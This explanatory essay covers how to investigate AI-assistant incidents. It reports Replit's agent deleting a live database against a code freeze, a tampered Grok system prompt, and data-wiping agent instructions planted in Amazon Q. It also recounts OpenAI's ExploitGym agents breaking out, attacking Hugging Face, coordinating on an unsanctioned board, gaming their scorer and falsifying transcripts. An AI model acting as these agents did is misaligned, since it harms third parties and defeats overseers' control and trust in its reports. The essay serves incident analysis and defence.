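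He did not need to determine intent to recover his data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as including database changes. Trying the rollback was a better independent check on the agent's claim than consulting the guide.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The planning mode suggests that the code freeze had been only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Separating the databases protects customers whether an agent misunderstands an instruction, disregards it or follows an attacker's, as long as the agent has no other route to the live data.

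### Instructions that somebody had changed

On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to people on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said there had been an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

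This was a compromise, even if the person responsible worked at xAI, because someone had deliberately altered the system's instructions. The "unauthorised" act was that person's, whereas at Replit the agent exceeded its permission.

The pattern of replies was strong evidence of a shared instruction. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes usually relate to the question and vary between conversations, but here the same irrelevant topic appeared in many people's conversations. Outsiders could not tell from the pattern who wrote the instruction or whether xAI had approved it. Only xAI had those records, so the public has had to rely on the company's account.

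According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. In May the company restored the earlier prompt, but had not said whether the change also caused another Grok response that drew attention. Knowing when each prompt changed would help answer this, because a prompt no longer in use could not have directly caused a later answer. xAI has since begun publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders can now compare versions, although they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

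Amazon Q users had no strange output to notice. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that an intruder added code to the product's source on 13 July 2025, and that it went out to customers in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The code contained instructions for an AI agent to delete files and cloud resources. These instructions came with the product itself, unlike those in an ordinary prompt injection. Security researchers raised the alarm on 23 July.

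AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, changed its account of the incident within two days. In its first bulletin, AWS said that a potentially unapproved modification had been "attempted" and that no end-users were affected. In the revised version, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), it said that the intruder had used an access credential with overly broad permissions, that customers had received the malicious code, and that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The first bulletin did not make clear that the intruder's mistake had protected customers.

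The intruder gave a different account of how the code got in. According to CyberInsider, a researcher who searched public event logs found no trace of the request the intruder claimed to have made. AWS's explanation is more specific and probably better informed, but it relies on records outsiders cannot see.

If the code had worked, a customer might have watched a coding assistant delete files without permission, much as Lemkin did. But Replit needed to restrict what its agent could reach, whereas Amazon's customers needed to remove a bad version of the software. AWS published a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, so that customers could recognise that version.

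Reinstalling the official software would not have helped before the researchers raised the alarm. The official version was itself compromised for six days, so a fresh download would have been identical to the suspect copy. Customers would have needed an earlier release to get a clean copy.

A year later, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed other weaknesses in the same family of products. One could let a malicious project run commands automatically if the user agreed to trust the project. This could also look to the user like an assistant overstepping, although the commands would come from the project's files.

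### The intruder that turned out to be a test

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. The company's staff did not know which model the agents used, but thought it might have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. They reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

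The staff were right that AI agents had carried out the intrusion. They closed the weakness, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, which were sensible steps against any intruder. They could not yet tell that the agents came from a test at another company.

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym in an environment meant to be isolated, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's security staff to an ExploitGym run, but nothing yet connected that activity with Hugging Face.

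The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When the two companies compared their findings, three details matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials in its own response.
- The name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The outside account appeared there too.

The credentials may be the weakest of these matches, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. The server name and the storage account are much less likely to be coincidences. An outside attacker could perhaps have left OpenAI's server name as a false trail, but OpenAI's own records also showed its agents' activity. The two companies had collected their evidence separately, so each company's evidence could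 be used to check the other's. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

The company's staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unsanctioned message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found signs that an internal software store had been taken over at administrator level. They shut it down, and testing resumed two days later.

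The leaders handling that outage did not understand why the message board mattered, much as the engineers in Jakarta never learned that the Lion Air crew's stick shaker had been running. The June responders correctly identified the source of the activity but mistakenly treated the activity as safe to continue.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse their records, which contained more than 17,000 events, with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests, so the staff used a downloadable model on their own machines. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the agents had also left test code that resembled malicious software, and the staff rebuilt any system they were unsure about. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the agents' monologues cluttered the records.

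After the intrusion was traced to OpenAI, Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why the US authorities had not charged the company under computer-crime law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an early internet worm that also began as an experiment, and added that the same act by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### What the agents were after

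OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. The customer data they reached fits this, since an account quoted by Schneier lists only five datasets, whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reached a somewhat different conclusion after sending two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This inference concerns the goal that the agents' reasoning and actions served, not what, if anything, the agents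 experienced.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Agents soon found a way to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had read about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them, so they looked for ways to make a false solution pass. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

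Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that being stuck helped cause the behaviour, although a task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible.

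In its August account, OpenAI partly agrees with METR. It still says that looking up solutions was a primary motive, but adds that many agents kept working on Hugging Face after they had their flags because they were concerned about the scorer. Both explanations can be true, since hundreds of agents took part and gave various reasons in their transcripts. The attack had no effect on their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

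METR's evidence has some weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators had so much text to review that they had to rely on AI analysts they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says these were easily noticed trials and the team saw no successful changes to the original transcripts. He also says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

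These problems probably do not overturn the main inference, which is based on a pattern across many transcripts and messages. They matter more to anyone trying to reconstruct what a single agent did. The investigation also did not establish why the models had become so persistent. OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, but METR did not check this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

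### Asking the assistant what happened

When Lemkin pressed Replit's agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgement. This statement is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because an angry question tends to prompt an apology, and a language model can write a fitting one without any record of what led to the deletion. The agent also said that it had run database commands without permission, which a log could confirm, though a log could not confirm that it had panicked.

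Grok may have given a more accurate account. Neowin reports that it allegedly said it had been instructed to address the South African topic, which fits what xAI later found. It could have been right because a model receives the system prompt as text and can sometimes repeat it. A Claude conversation, by contrast, would not normally contain any sign that the request had gone to the wrong server.

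An assistant's account is more useful when it concerns something the assistant can read, such as its instructions, a file or a list of its earlier commands. How the user asks also matters. In an invented example, an assistant with altered instructions says yes to "Were you told to say this?" 60% of the time, and an unaltered one wrongly says yes 30% of the time. A yes then only doubles the odds of tampering. If a neutral request to quote its instructions cuts the false reports to 5% and the true reports stay at 60%, a report of tampering multiplies the odds by 12. An attacker could make truthful answers much rarer by also ordering the assistant to deny everything.

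The reasoning that METR read is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. The agents wrote it as they worked, before anyone had accused them, and investigators could compare it with what each agent did next. It also openly described cheating, which agents trying to look innocent would have had reason to leave out. But the agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts, and some tried to falsify those transcripts, so the reasoning still needed checking.

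### Records, copies and other users

Other kinds of evidence do not depend on the assistant's honesty or self-knowledge. The table shows what to expect from each, though nobody has tested these expectations across many incidents.

| Evidence | Fault in the service | Agent exceeds its permission | Altered instructions or code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version record | Often a recent, approved change | Perhaps no change | A change nobody approved |
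| Log of actions | May show errors or an odd route | Shows the forbidden act after ordinary instructions | May show the act following the altered text |
| Same request on a clean copy | Usually works | May go wrong again | Usually works |
| Other users' reports | Similar trouble for some | Often only one user affected | Similar trouble for those with the altered version |

Operators can run the same request on a clean copy of a system to see whether the fault lies in the request or the system. Claude users had something close to a clean copy, because Amazon and Google also offered the model on their own platforms. The second and third bugs did not affect those platforms, and the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's. A user who got clearly better answers there could have concluded that the problem was on Anthropic's side. But the comparison could not have settled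 the accusation that Anthropic had reduced quality on purpose, because the results would have looked the same either way.

Intermittent faults are also hard to reproduce. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a user who sends 100 separate requests has only about a 55% chance of encountering it. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there as a precaution. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether their debugging tools were on, so failing to reproduce it was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

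The version record is the best way to tell a fault from tampering, because it can show who made a change and whether anyone approved it. But developers usually keep it private, and it helps only if someone compares its dates with those of the complaints. At Anthropic, the staff who saw the reports had no clear way to connect them with recent changes.

Other users' reports can help show when an assistant's behaviour changed. Vague complaints that it has become stupid are hard to tell from ordinary dissatisfaction, and they may multiply once people have read that something is wrong. Specific reports are more useful, and Anthropic says that examples of unexpected behaviour, and patterns across different uses, helped it isolate the bugs. If a user reports a Thai word in an English answer, along with the time, model and platform, engineers can compare those details with their list of changes.
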